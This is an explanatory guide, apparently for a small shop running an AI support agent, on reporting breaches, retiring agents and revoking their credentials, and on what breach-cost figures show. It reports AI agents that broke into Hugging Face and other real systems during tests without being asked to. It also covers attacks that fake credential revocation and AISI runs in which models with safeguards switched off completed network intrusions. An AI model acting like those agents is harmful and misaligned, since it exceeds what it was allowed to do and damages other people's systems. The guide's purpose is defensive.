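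Services Australia has also been slow to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 cases (71%), the agency reported the breach at least 50 days after learning of it.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first notice "inadequate". It is also critical of the government, whose procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for this kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether the breach was anything new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

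The shop could make the same mistake if its plan applied only to "attacks". It should define an incident by its effect, such as a customer's details reaching a stranger, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Laws on reporting

The breach has not yet led to a new legal duty. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but on reporting, the review proposed only that officials consider mandatory deadlines, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach's direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

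*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a UK parliamentary report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop AI systems among the gaps in regulation.

A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to suspend or shut down their most powerful models. They would also have to report certain serious events, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that this applies only to events outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so the reporting requirement would probably not have covered it. The draft dates from three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and lawmakers could still change it.

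### Whom to tell, and when

Privacy laws and contracts may already set deadlines for the shop to report an incident, and these deadlines vary by country. The shop should look them up in advance and put the shortest one in its incident plan. If it sold its agent as a product in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties would also apply.

| Whom to tell | When | What they need |
|---|---|---|
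| Payment company, email provider and AI company | Within the first hour, by phone and through their security contacts | Which credentials to cancel and which logs to keep |
| Owner of any outside system the agent entered | The same day | Times in UTC, what the agent did, and how it got in |
| Affected customers | As soon as the shop knows who they are | What leaked and how to protect themselves |
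| Privacy regulator, police and insurer | By the legal or contractual deadline, and sooner if the harm is continuing | The facts so far, with updates to follow |

Early notices need care because the first account of an incident is often wrong, a public warning can alarm people who were never affected, and details of an unrepaired flaw can help other attackers. These are mostly objections to publishing too early. They apply much less to a private call to the owner of a system that the shop's agent has entered, since the owner may have no other way of finding out.

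The first notice can be short, as long as it separates what the shop knows from what it is still checking. Hugging Face published its account within about five days of the break-in, before it knew who was responsible or whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It still advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

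## Retiring an agent

The support agent's register entry gives a retirement date of 31 December 2027. If the shop only switched off the harness that day, the agent's keys would still work, other services would still send it messages, and its notes on customers would still be on the server. Retiring the agent means dealing with all of these.

### When to retire an agent

The date is a backstop. Any of five events should make the shop consider retiring the agent sooner.

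| Trigger | Example at the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose has ended | Customers now claim refunds on a self-service page | Retire |
| The owner has left | The head of support resigns and nobody takes over the agent | Find a new owner within a month, or retire |
| A component is no longer supported | The AI company withdraws the model, or a library's maintainers stop releasing fixes | Replace the component and retest, or retire |
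| Nobody uses it | The agent has processed no emails for 90 days | Ask the owner why, and retire unless there is a good reason |
| The risk exceeds the value | The agent now handles ten emails a day, but a break-in would cost as much as ever | Cut its permissions, or retire |

The 90-day threshold comes from *Agent Decommissioning*, an open framework on GitHub, which treats inactivity as a reason for review, not automatic removal. An agent that helps with the annual accounts may sit idle for ten months and still be worth keeping, though its operator could disable its keys during that time.

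*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists further reasons to revoke an agent's access, including a changed prompt, poisoned memory and a leaked credential. Most of these call for pausing the agent and issuing new keys, not retiring it. According to the paper, revocation is also harder for agents than for departing staff. This may be partly because an employee leaves on a known date, while an agent can remain in place after it stops being useful without anyone noticing.

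### Twenty-one things to remove

The shop should retire the agent by following these steps in order. The fourth step mentions a webhook, which is a web address where a program receives automatic notices from another service.

| Step | What it covers at the shop | Items to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tell those who depend on the agent | Support workers, the finance team and the suppliers | 0 |
| 2. Stop new work | The rule that passes new emails to the harness | 1 |
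| 3. Revoke every credential | The four keys in the register, the key for the rented model, the test copy's practice payment key, and the agent's identity at the authorisation service | 7 |
| 4. Remove webhooks and scheduled jobs | Notices of new emails and completed refunds; the morning test, the nightly log comparison and the memory backup | 5 |
| 5. Withdraw tool servers | The order tool, the database tool and the connection to the payment company's tool server | 3 |
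| 6. Delete or hand over data | Memory notes, their backups, the AI company's copies, the harness with its settings, and the control page | 5 |
| 7. Keep the logs the law requires | A restricted archive with a deletion date | 0 |
| 8. Close the register entry | The entry stays, with the date and the test results | 0 |

That makes 21 items, but the register's credentials row lists only four. The key for the rented model is easy to miss because it doesn't give access to the shop's own systems. A thief could still use it to run up charges, and possibly to read files or conversations stored with the AI company.

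The first step needs the most advance notice. If no other system takes over the agent's 400 emails a day, support staff will have to handle them. At five minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work a day, which requires at least four full-time staff. Other programs may also depend on the agent without anyone knowing. The shop could stop the agent for a week before deleting anything, so that engineers can restore it if, for example, a report the finance team relies on stops arriving.

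In an emergency, the shop halts the agent at once. In a planned retirement, it can let the agent finish its current emails, so that no customer gets a refund that is missing from their record. *Decommissioning AI Agents*, by the cyber-risk software vendor Kovrr, recommends freezing new work, letting work in progress finish, redirecting whatever still arrives and only then revoking credentials. *Agent Decommissioning and Retirement* (Vaughan, 2026) revokes credentials before blocking new requests. Kovrr's sequence suits the support agent better, because under Vaughan's, new emails would reach an agent that can no longer look up orders. But Vaughan's process usefully begins by saving what the agent has learned and mapping what depends on it.

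After revoking an agent's keys, an engineer at the shop also has to delete its identity from the authorisation service and remove it from every other system's list of permitted users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an identity that has only been revoked may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. The shop's authorisation service could then keep issuing new tokens to an agent that is still registered.

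Retiring an agent also means deciding what to do with the jobs it started. *ResidualAuth* (2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation cancels the permission of the manager who authorised the export. The export should stop if it depended entirely on that permission, but it may go ahead if somebody else had independently approved it. A list of current permissions can look the same in both cases, so only a record of who granted what can show whether the export should stop. When retiring an agent, it is simpler to cancel everything it scheduled and have a person recreate any job the shop still needs.

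### Trying every old key and address

An engineer should confirm that the agent's keys have been revoked by trying to use them. Before revoking anything, she sends a harmless request with each key, such as a lookup of a test order, and checks that it works. Otherwise, a later refusal might only mean that she mistyped the request. After the revocation, she repeats the requests from a computer outside the shop's network, using copies of the keys that she destroys afterward.

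She also sends a message to each webhook, calls each tool, tries to open the control page, and emails the support address to check that a person answers. Together, these tests cover 14 of the 21 items. She has to inspect six others directly, for example by checking the next morning that no scheduled job ran. The shop has to rely on the AI company's word about the copies that company holds.

One refused request is weak evidence that a deleted key has stopped working for good, because the key may keep working for a while. In ten trials reported in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) deleted a key and sent three to five requests a second until it stopped working. This took from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16, although Google's console had displayed a message that the key could no longer make requests. Leon works for Aikido, which sells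 security software, but Google, after first declining to act on the report, reopened it in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Long delays are not inevitable, since Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds.

The deletion reached Google's servers at different times. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. At a 5% success rate, a single request would have a 95% chance of failing even though the key still worked. The engineer would need 59 requests for a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95), assuming the requests are independent. Leon advises treating deletion as a 30-minute operation. Retirement is rarely urgent, so the engineer can test again after an hour, a day and a week. The last test might also show that somebody has restored a key, which Google's console allows.

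### Why an acknowledgement is not proof

When the shop revokes a key, the service usually replies that the key has been revoked. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the revocation process into six stages. The fifth involves a gateway, a program that decides whether to pass an agent's call on to a tool.

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a message about the revocation.
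3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent's calls.
6. None of the agent's later calls takes effect.

Researchers tested a system with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation, but the researchers had blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways, so those four kept using the old permission. Of 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 reached these four gateways. They let all 112 through, and each call created a real file or database record. Once the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

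The result was identical in 30 rounds and again on a second set of machines. The count of 112 calls depends entirely on how the researchers divided the calls, so it is not an estimate of how often revocation fails. But the experiment does show why the first four stages can't prove the last two: the records from those first stages look the same whether or not the gateways have started refusing calls.

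Liu and colleagues also tried this with a live agent that chose its own next step. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 calls the agent then made. When it did not reach them, the agent made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed a file or database.

An attacker can create the same false impression deliberately. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies SAGA, a research system in which a central service keeps a registry of agents and decides which agents may contact each other. An attacker who controls part of that service can discard an owner's revocation and return a false acknowledgement. The owner then believes the agent is gone while others can still reach it. The paper analyses one research design, so it does not show how often such attacks occur.

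Laws and colleagues propose an external audit as a remedy. The auditor registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to reach it. If the attempt succeeds, the revocation did not work. The expected time to detection is δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m), where δ is the time between audits, m is the number of checks in each audit, α is the chance that the service cheats on a given check, and q is the chance that the check detects the cheating. If a service cheats on 10% of checks, every check detects any cheating, and a daily audit makes four checks, detection takes about 2.9 days on average.

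The formula assumes that the attacker can't distinguish the auditor from an ordinary user. It would also give the shop a misleading result if an attacker wanted to preserve only the support agent's access, because the service would then handle every dummy agent correctly. The shop should therefore test the retired agent's own keys, even if it also runs regular audits with dummies.

### How a forgotten agent becomes a way in

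Suppose the shop replaces the support agent and skips these steps. Nobody patches the old server, and its alerts go to an engineer who has left. When the AI company withdraws the model, the agent stops answering emails and everyone assumes it has been shut down. But its database key still works. A year later, an attacker finds the key in an old backup and uses the agent's trusted account to copy customer records.

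Pillar Security's *Untracked Agent Decommissioning* gives a similar example, in which a company stops using a pilot agent but leaves its identity, tool-server connections and nightly task active for months. The example is an illustration rather than a reported case, and Pillar Security sells protection for AI systems.

A breach in 2026 involved an agent product that its maker, Context, was retiring. The product was a consumer office suite, launched in June 2025, with agents that could act in users' other applications. According to Context's *Security Update* (2026), the company stopped an intruder in its cloud account in March, then shut down the account and hosting to finish retiring the product. On 19 April, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken some users' access tokens before the shutdown.

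The attacker apparently used one of those tokens to get into the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel was not a customer of Context, but at least one employee had signed up with a work account and granted the product every permission it requested. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's account, moved into Vercel's internal systems and read settings in which customers had stored keys and passwords. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

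Neither company says when the attacker first used the token, so the case does not prove that a badly handled retirement caused the breach. It shows that closing a product's servers does not disable stolen tokens, because another company issued them and still accepts them. Vercel similarly told its own customers that deleting a project or an account would not make them safe, and that they should replace the secrets first.

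The available figures on dormant credentials come from companies that sell protection against them. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) cites data from Token Security, which sells software for managing machine and agent identities. In that data, 65.4% of deployed "agentic chatbots" had never been used but still had active credentials. This suggests that forgotten access is common among the organisations Token Security observed, which may not be typical. The figure does not measure how often attackers use that access.

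Sophos, which sells security software and services, asked organisations about the causes of identity breaches. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 40.6% named weak management of machine identities, just behind human error at 42.7%. Respondents could evidently name several causes, since the percentages add up to far more than 100. The machine-identity figure covers orphaned service accounts, but also permanent passwords and keys stored in code, so it doesn't show how many breaches began with a forgotten account.

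Together, this evidence reasonably supports the claim that organisations leave many unused credentials active, but it is a poor guide to how much harm results. Removing an unused key takes very little effort, so the shop doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm to justify it.

### Abandoned cameras and abandoned agents

Internet-connected devices have had this problem for years. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) describes how makers and owners deployed them with little thought for long-term maintenance. Updates failed, security certificates expired, the online services behind the devices changed, and owners abandoned devices in the field. Many had built-in passwords and software that nobody could patch. The Mirai botnet took over huge numbers of insecure cameras and video recorders and used them to attack other systems.

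Like those devices, agents are cheap to set up and easy to forget, but the comparison has limits. Many of the cameras Mirai infected were probably still in use, so they are better evidence about neglected devices than about abandoned ones. A camera on a warehouse roof is also hard to retrieve, whereas an engineer who knows an agent exists can remove it in a day or two. But a hijacked camera mostly gave attackers an internet connection, while an old agent's key may give them access to a customer database.

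The two problems combine when an agent runs inside a machine. Morabito and Tatipamula point out that AI models and prompts change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices may stay in service for decades. The buyer of such a machine should ask how long the maker will support the agent and whether the machine can work safely without it.

### ETSI's provisions and a gap in the joint guidance

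ETSI's standard has two provisions on the end of an AI system's life, and both require developers and operators to involve the data custodians. When they decommission a model or system, they must securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". When they transfer training data or a model to another organisation, they must securely dispose of those assets, so that security problems don't pass from one system to the next.

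The shop is its own data custodian, so it should name the person who decides what happens to customers' data. The transfer provision doesn't mention an agent's memory, but its reasoning applies if the shop gives the old agent's notes to a replacement, because any planted note would be passed on too. An engineer should check the notes first and transfer only those the new agent needs.

Neither provision mentions revoking credentials, sets a deadline or requires a test. An operator could arguably comply by deleting every setting on its server, even if the payment company still accepted the agent's key. *AI Debris* (2026), which proposes its own protocol for decommissioning AI, warns of such "paper compliance", governance that looks strong in documents but fails in practice. Prakash and colleagues add that no standard specifies what evidence an organisation should keep to show that it has removed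 an agent's access.

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners covers designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but has no retirement stage. Some of its advice still helps with retirement, such as regularly comparing the organisation's registry with the agents that are actually running, and using credentials that expire when a job is complete. The shop could go further and set the agent's right to request new tokens to expire on its retirement date, so that it would lose access even if everyone forgot about it.

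### Deleting data without destroying evidence

ETSI requires operators to delete data when they retire a system, but it also requires them to keep logs that can support incident investigations. Privacy laws commonly bar companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, while tax laws may require them to keep records of refunds for years.

There are good arguments on both sides. OpenAI needed old records to find the Medicare portal breach, but an archive of customers' emails is also worth stealing, as Cloudflare's support cases were. The word "applicable" in ETSI's provision seems to leave room for a compromise, in which the shop treats each kind of data differently:

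| Data | At retirement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and tokens | Revoke them, and destroy all copies after the last test | Keep only their identifiers, so that old log entries make sense |
| Memory notes | Move them to the archive with the source of each note | Delete after 12 months |
| Full text of the model's input and output | Move it to the archive | Delete after 12 months |
| Log entries for refunds | Keep | Delete when tax law allows |
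| System prompt, harness code and version numbers | Keep one copy without any secrets | Delete with the archive |

The 12-month period is an example, and the shop should take legal advice on the actual periods. It should encrypt the archive, require two people to open it, and record the deletion date in the register. If the shop discovers an incident or receives a legal claim, it has to suspend deletion of anything relevant.

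If there is any sign of an attack, the shop should save the evidence first, as it would in an emergency stop. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating suspect memory and recording its origin and what the agent derived from it before anyone deletes the memory. According to the survey, existing studies support this advice but do not prove it.

The agent's entries in the customer database also outlast it. If one of them wrongly exempts a customer from sending photographs, support workers may keep honouring it for years. The shop should label all the agent's entries and check the unusual ones while it still has the memory notes and emails that explain them.

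Someone could also retire an agent to hide a mistake. The person who ran the agent should therefore not approve the deletion, and the agent should have no part in the decision. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it.

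## What the figures show about breach losses and gains in defence

The register, tests, patches and shutdown drills all take the shop's time and money. Whether they are worth it depends partly on how often breaches happen, how much breaches cost and how much defences reduce the losses. Published figures allow only rough estimates, and people who quote the figures use "AI breach" for quite different events.

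### Three kinds of AI breach

| What happened | Example | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacked an AI system | The theft of Drift's access tokens | Organisations that use the system |
| An agent did harm that nobody asked for | The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | The operator, and anyone whose systems the agent can reach |
| An attacker used AI as a tool | A breach reported in Spain in September 2026 | Any organisation, even one with no agents |

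If the shop switched off its support agent, nobody could attack the agent, and it couldn't do harm on its own. But an attacker could still use AI to break into the shop's website.

Most documented cases of unprompted harm come from tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model behind the attempted supply chain attack that helped prompt the NCSC's August advice.

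The same event can also be counted differently depending on who reports it. OpenAI would describe the Hugging Face break-in as harm by its own agents, but Hugging Face could only describe an unidentified intruder in its first disclosure.

### The breach reported in Spain

In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a data breach carried out with an AI agent. *La AEPD registra el primer ataque con agente de IA* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that an outsider used an agent built on a well-known language model. The agent looked for vulnerabilities in generic files, logged in and explored the application by itself. It then changed personal data and opened invoices.

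Spain's data protection agency was still investigating, according to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026), so this account of the breach is the notifying organisation's and not an official finding. *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) reports the agency's view that AI creates no new threats but makes known techniques faster, more adaptable and easier to use at scale.

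The case is evidence that such attacks happen, but not of how often. The agency received 4,494 breach notifications in the 12 months to June 2026, according to AEPD's *informe brechas junio 2026* (2026). An organisation with poor logs might never learn that its intruder was an agent, so these notifications may include earlier cases. The monthly average roughly doubled, from 244 in the second half of 2025 to 505 in the first half of 2026. The totals alone are not enough to attribute that rise to AI, since one breach at a large supplier can lead many of its customers to file notifications.

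### IBM's figures and what they are shares of

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the most widely quoted study of breach costs each year, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The average cost was $4.99 million. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that this was 12% higher than the previous year and that the average in the United States was $11.5 million.

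These costs are partly estimates. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the study is based on interviews, and security teams use it to justify their budgets. Lost business, one of the two largest categories of cost, has to be estimated because it includes sales that never happened.

Several of the figures concern AI, and they have different bases:

| IBM's figure | What it describes |
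|---|---|
| About 25% | Share of malicious breaches in which the attacker used AI |
| $6.04 million, against $5.03 million | Average cost when the attacker used AI, and when the attacker did not |
| 21% | Share of breaches that involved an attack on AI models or applications |
| 92% | Share of the organisations in that 21% that lacked proper access controls for AI |
| 43% | Shadow AI; press accounts disagree on the base |

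The two averages in the second row come from Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*. The average is about $1 million higher for AI-driven attacks, but part of that gap may reflect who the victims were. IBM found that 62% of AI-driven attacks targeted critical infrastructure, most often financial services and energy. Breaches in those two sectors cost an average of $6.3 million and $5.2 million respectively, counting attacks with and without AI. In the UK, more than one in five malicious breaches involved AI-generated attacks, yet the average cost of a breach fell to £3.13 million, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026).

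Most of these attacks were also unlike the one in Spain. Baker Donelson reports that 45% used deepfakes, which imitate a real person's voice or face. AI-enabled malware and AI-written phishing messages made up 19% each. Intrusions that an agent carries out step by step are probably a small part of the total.

If 21% of the 602 organisations had their AI attacked, the 92% figure is based on only about 126 organisations, of which about 116 lacked proper access controls. The figure would mean little if nearly every organisation lacked such controls, but IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% used access controls on their AI models and data, so about 60% did not. If that 60% applies to all 602, about half of the organisations whose AI was not attacked lacked the controls, compared with 92% of those whose AI was attacked.

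That large difference fits the advice to limit what an agent can reach, but it is only an association. A company that rushed to install AI everywhere may have had both weaker controls and more for attackers to target, and a company that has just had a breach may judge its old controls more harshly. The most common causes IBM lists also fit the earlier cases. They were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%).

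IBM also reports an average cost of $5.89 million for prompt injection attacks and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker works out private training data from a model's answers. Only about 126 organisations had their AI attacked, so each average probably depends on a few dozen companies at most, too few for the shop to conclude that model inversion costs more.

### The disputed 43%

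IBM's press release and summary page leave out the 43% figure for shadow AI, and reporters describe it differently. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) calls it a share of security incidents, while Callahan (2026), in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, calls it a share of all breaches.

The 43% is most likely the share of the 602 organisations that had a breach involving shadow AI, or about 259. The sources all compare it with 20% a year earlier, which ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* describes as a share of the 600 organisations surveyed. Callahan's reading is equivalent if IBM studied one breach per organisation. Cybersecurity Dive's is not, because a company can have hundreds of security incidents for every breach.

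IBM's averages give this reading some support. Joos reports that incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average and others $4.70 million. The overall average of $4.99 million implies that about 46% of the organisations had an incident involving AI. That is more than twice the 21% whose AI was attacked, so the wider category probably includes shadow AI, and a share of 43% would roughly fit the averages.

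The figure counts breaches that involved shadow AI, whether or not shadow AI caused them. These breaches cost an average of $5.39 million, according to Baker Donelson.

The base is also unclear for the 68% that lacked AI governance policies. Baker Donelson treats this as a share of organisations with an AI-related incident, but ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) applies it to organisations in general. Anyone using these percentages in a budget request should first check the base in the full report.

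### Why a study of breached companies gives no breach rate

Every organisation in IBM's study had a breach, so the study can't show how likely a breach is.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 companies run agents, and a survey finds that 20% of breached companies run them. If 100 companies were breached, 20 of them ran agents, so the breach rate among companies with agents was 1%. If 1,000 companies were breached, 200 of them ran agents, and the rate was 10%. The survey's 20% figure is consistent with both rates.

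The survey also can't show whether agents add to the risk. In this example they don't, because companies without agents were breached at the same rates (80 of 8,000, or 800 of 8,000) as companies with them. Someone could still write a headline saying that one in five breached companies ran agents.

A rise in the share of breaches doesn't show that each company's risk has risen, either. Attacks on AI systems rose from 13% of breaches to 21% in a year, according to Baker Donelson. If the number of companies with AI systems worth attacking grew by about 60% in that year, the risk to each of them may not have changed. IBM's statement that AI-driven attacks "increased by 56%" also seems to describe a share of breaches, which would have been about 16% the year before. It doesn't show how many attacks took place.

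A study that measured the breach rate would have to follow a group of companies, most of which would never have a breach, and count the breaches over a year or more. Insurers are probably best placed to do this, because they know how many of their customers never make a claim.

The $4.99 million average is also a poor estimate of the shop's possible loss. It comes from organisations in 17 industries that agreed to take part in a study, and a small online retailer has fewer records, fewer staff and less business to lose.

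### The $1.93 million saving

Organisations that use AI and automation extensively in security lost $1.93 million less per breach than organisations that use none, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). This is IBM's main figure on the gains from AI in defence. The extensive users also took 65 fewer days to identify and contain a breach, according to Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

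In its press release, IBM writes that companies using these tools "cut breach costs", but companies were not randomly assigned to use them. A company that can afford extensive security AI can probably also afford more analysts, better backups and a lawyer with breach experience. Users and non-users may also be in different countries or industries, and IBM's averages vary more between countries and industries than between users and non-users of security AI, with the US average $6.5 million above the global average.

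Security AI can appear to make breaches less costly simply because it detects more of the small ones. Suppose ten companies use security AI and ten do not, and in each group five have a $6 million breach and five have a $1 million breach. The companies with AI notice all their breaches, so their average loss is $3.5 million. The others notice only the large ones, so their average in a study of known breaches is $6 million. The study would show a saving of $2.5 million per breach, even though the tools had not reduced any company's losses.

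The study could also understate the benefit, because if security AI stops small breaches completely, only the large ones remain to be counted. Large companies may also have both more security AI and more expensive breaches. Without more detail, it is hard to tell which effect is bigger.

IBM has an interest in the result because it sells security software and services, and its article on the findings ends with advertisements for them. The figure may still be right. Finding an intruder two months sooner plausibly saves money, and breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, against $4.32 million for shorter ones. But a business case that used $1.93 million as the expected return on buying a tool would overstate the return, because even if the tool caused the whole saving, only companies that have a breach would save anything.

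### Better-designed tests of AI in defence

A better test gives AI a task with a known answer, or compares people who have the AI with similar people who don't.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, so they could tell which ones the systems missed. Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

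The models in those systems are well out of date, so the contest is best seen as early proof that automated repair can work and be cheap. The cost per working patch was higher than $152, because some tasks produced no patch. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. The contest did not measure whether faster repair leads to fewer breaches.

In a randomised trial that Microsoft ran and published in early 2024, experienced security analysts who had its Security Copilot assistant worked 22% faster and were 7% more accurate than those without it. The assistant was assigned at random, so the difference can't be due to better-funded teams having it. But Microsoft sells the assistant, and the analysts worked on prepared exercises rather than live incidents. Current models are far more capable, so the gain today could be quite different.

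Results from 2026 show a much greater ability to find flaws, but most lack a comparison group. Over two weeks, AISI used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI had not known about that mistake, so the models helped, but the exercise can't show whether the same staff would have found it in two weeks without the models.

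The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Richard Horne, head of the UK's NCSC, says AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The count doesn't show how much AI contributed compared with the maintainers, or how many of the flaws were serious.

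Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives rates of success. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, set two OpenAI models to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, though one did only slightly better, so the difficulty labels are a rough guide at best. The improvement between the two models is large at every level below elite. It matters as much for attack as for defence, because attackers and maintainers both start by finding the flaw. Maintainers then have to repair it without breaking anything else, which Irregular's challenges did not require.

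Half of the organisations in IBM's study used AI agents to hunt for threats or contain them, but only 18% used agents to find and manage vulnerabilities, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as the task that suits agents best.

### The UK test network

The strongest recent evidence on the attackers' side is a test AISI published on 1 December 2026. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can get into them without human help. AISI reported that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

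The new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger controls and, unlike the earlier range, no route that its designers left open on purpose, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

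| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the result is not just luck, at least on this network. AISI also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before.

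Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions, several of which favoured the models:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. They still had no login credentials.
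- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users.

The small size of the network could have helped or hindered the models, since they had less to search but also fewer ways in. They also had no internet access, which probably made the task harder. AISI regards the result as a minimum, because passing the range doesn't show the upper limit of a model's abilities. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

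Thesis9 also corrects the popular comparison between the five months AISI spent building the range and the roughly five hours a model took to beat it. Building a test and passing it are different tasks, and nobody has published a time for human attackers on the same network.

The test's most important limit is that it had no security team. Intruders who make mistakes set off alarms, and the test can't show whether these models would have avoided detection or kept their access afterwards. But many companies would not have reacted in time. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted less than one day, while breached organisations in IBM's study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, and Hugging Face took at least two days to detect the agents in its systems.

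The missing safeguards matter because an ordinary criminal can't simply ask the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to repeat the attack. OpenAI gives a version with fewer refusals only to approved security users, and monitors them. Open-weight models have no such access controls, and AISI found in 2026 that recent ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so if that gap held, an open model could match it between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurement does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

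### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do for now. His reason, as Martin reports it, is that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Defence often has no such signal. Attackers lose little when an attack fails, but a bad firewall rule or a faulty patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh and answer for each defensive action, which slows defenders down.

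This argument is convincing for defending live networks, but weaker for repairing software before anyone attacks it. Tests show clearly whether a program still crashes on a malicious file, and developers can run thousands of them on a copy without risk to customers. The systems in DARPA's contest did well at this kind of task. A maintainer's fix can also protect every user of a program, while an attacker has to break into each user's system separately. The advantage lasts only if users install the fix, and PHP2Shell showed how quickly attackers go after those who haven't.

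By late September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software originally built for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

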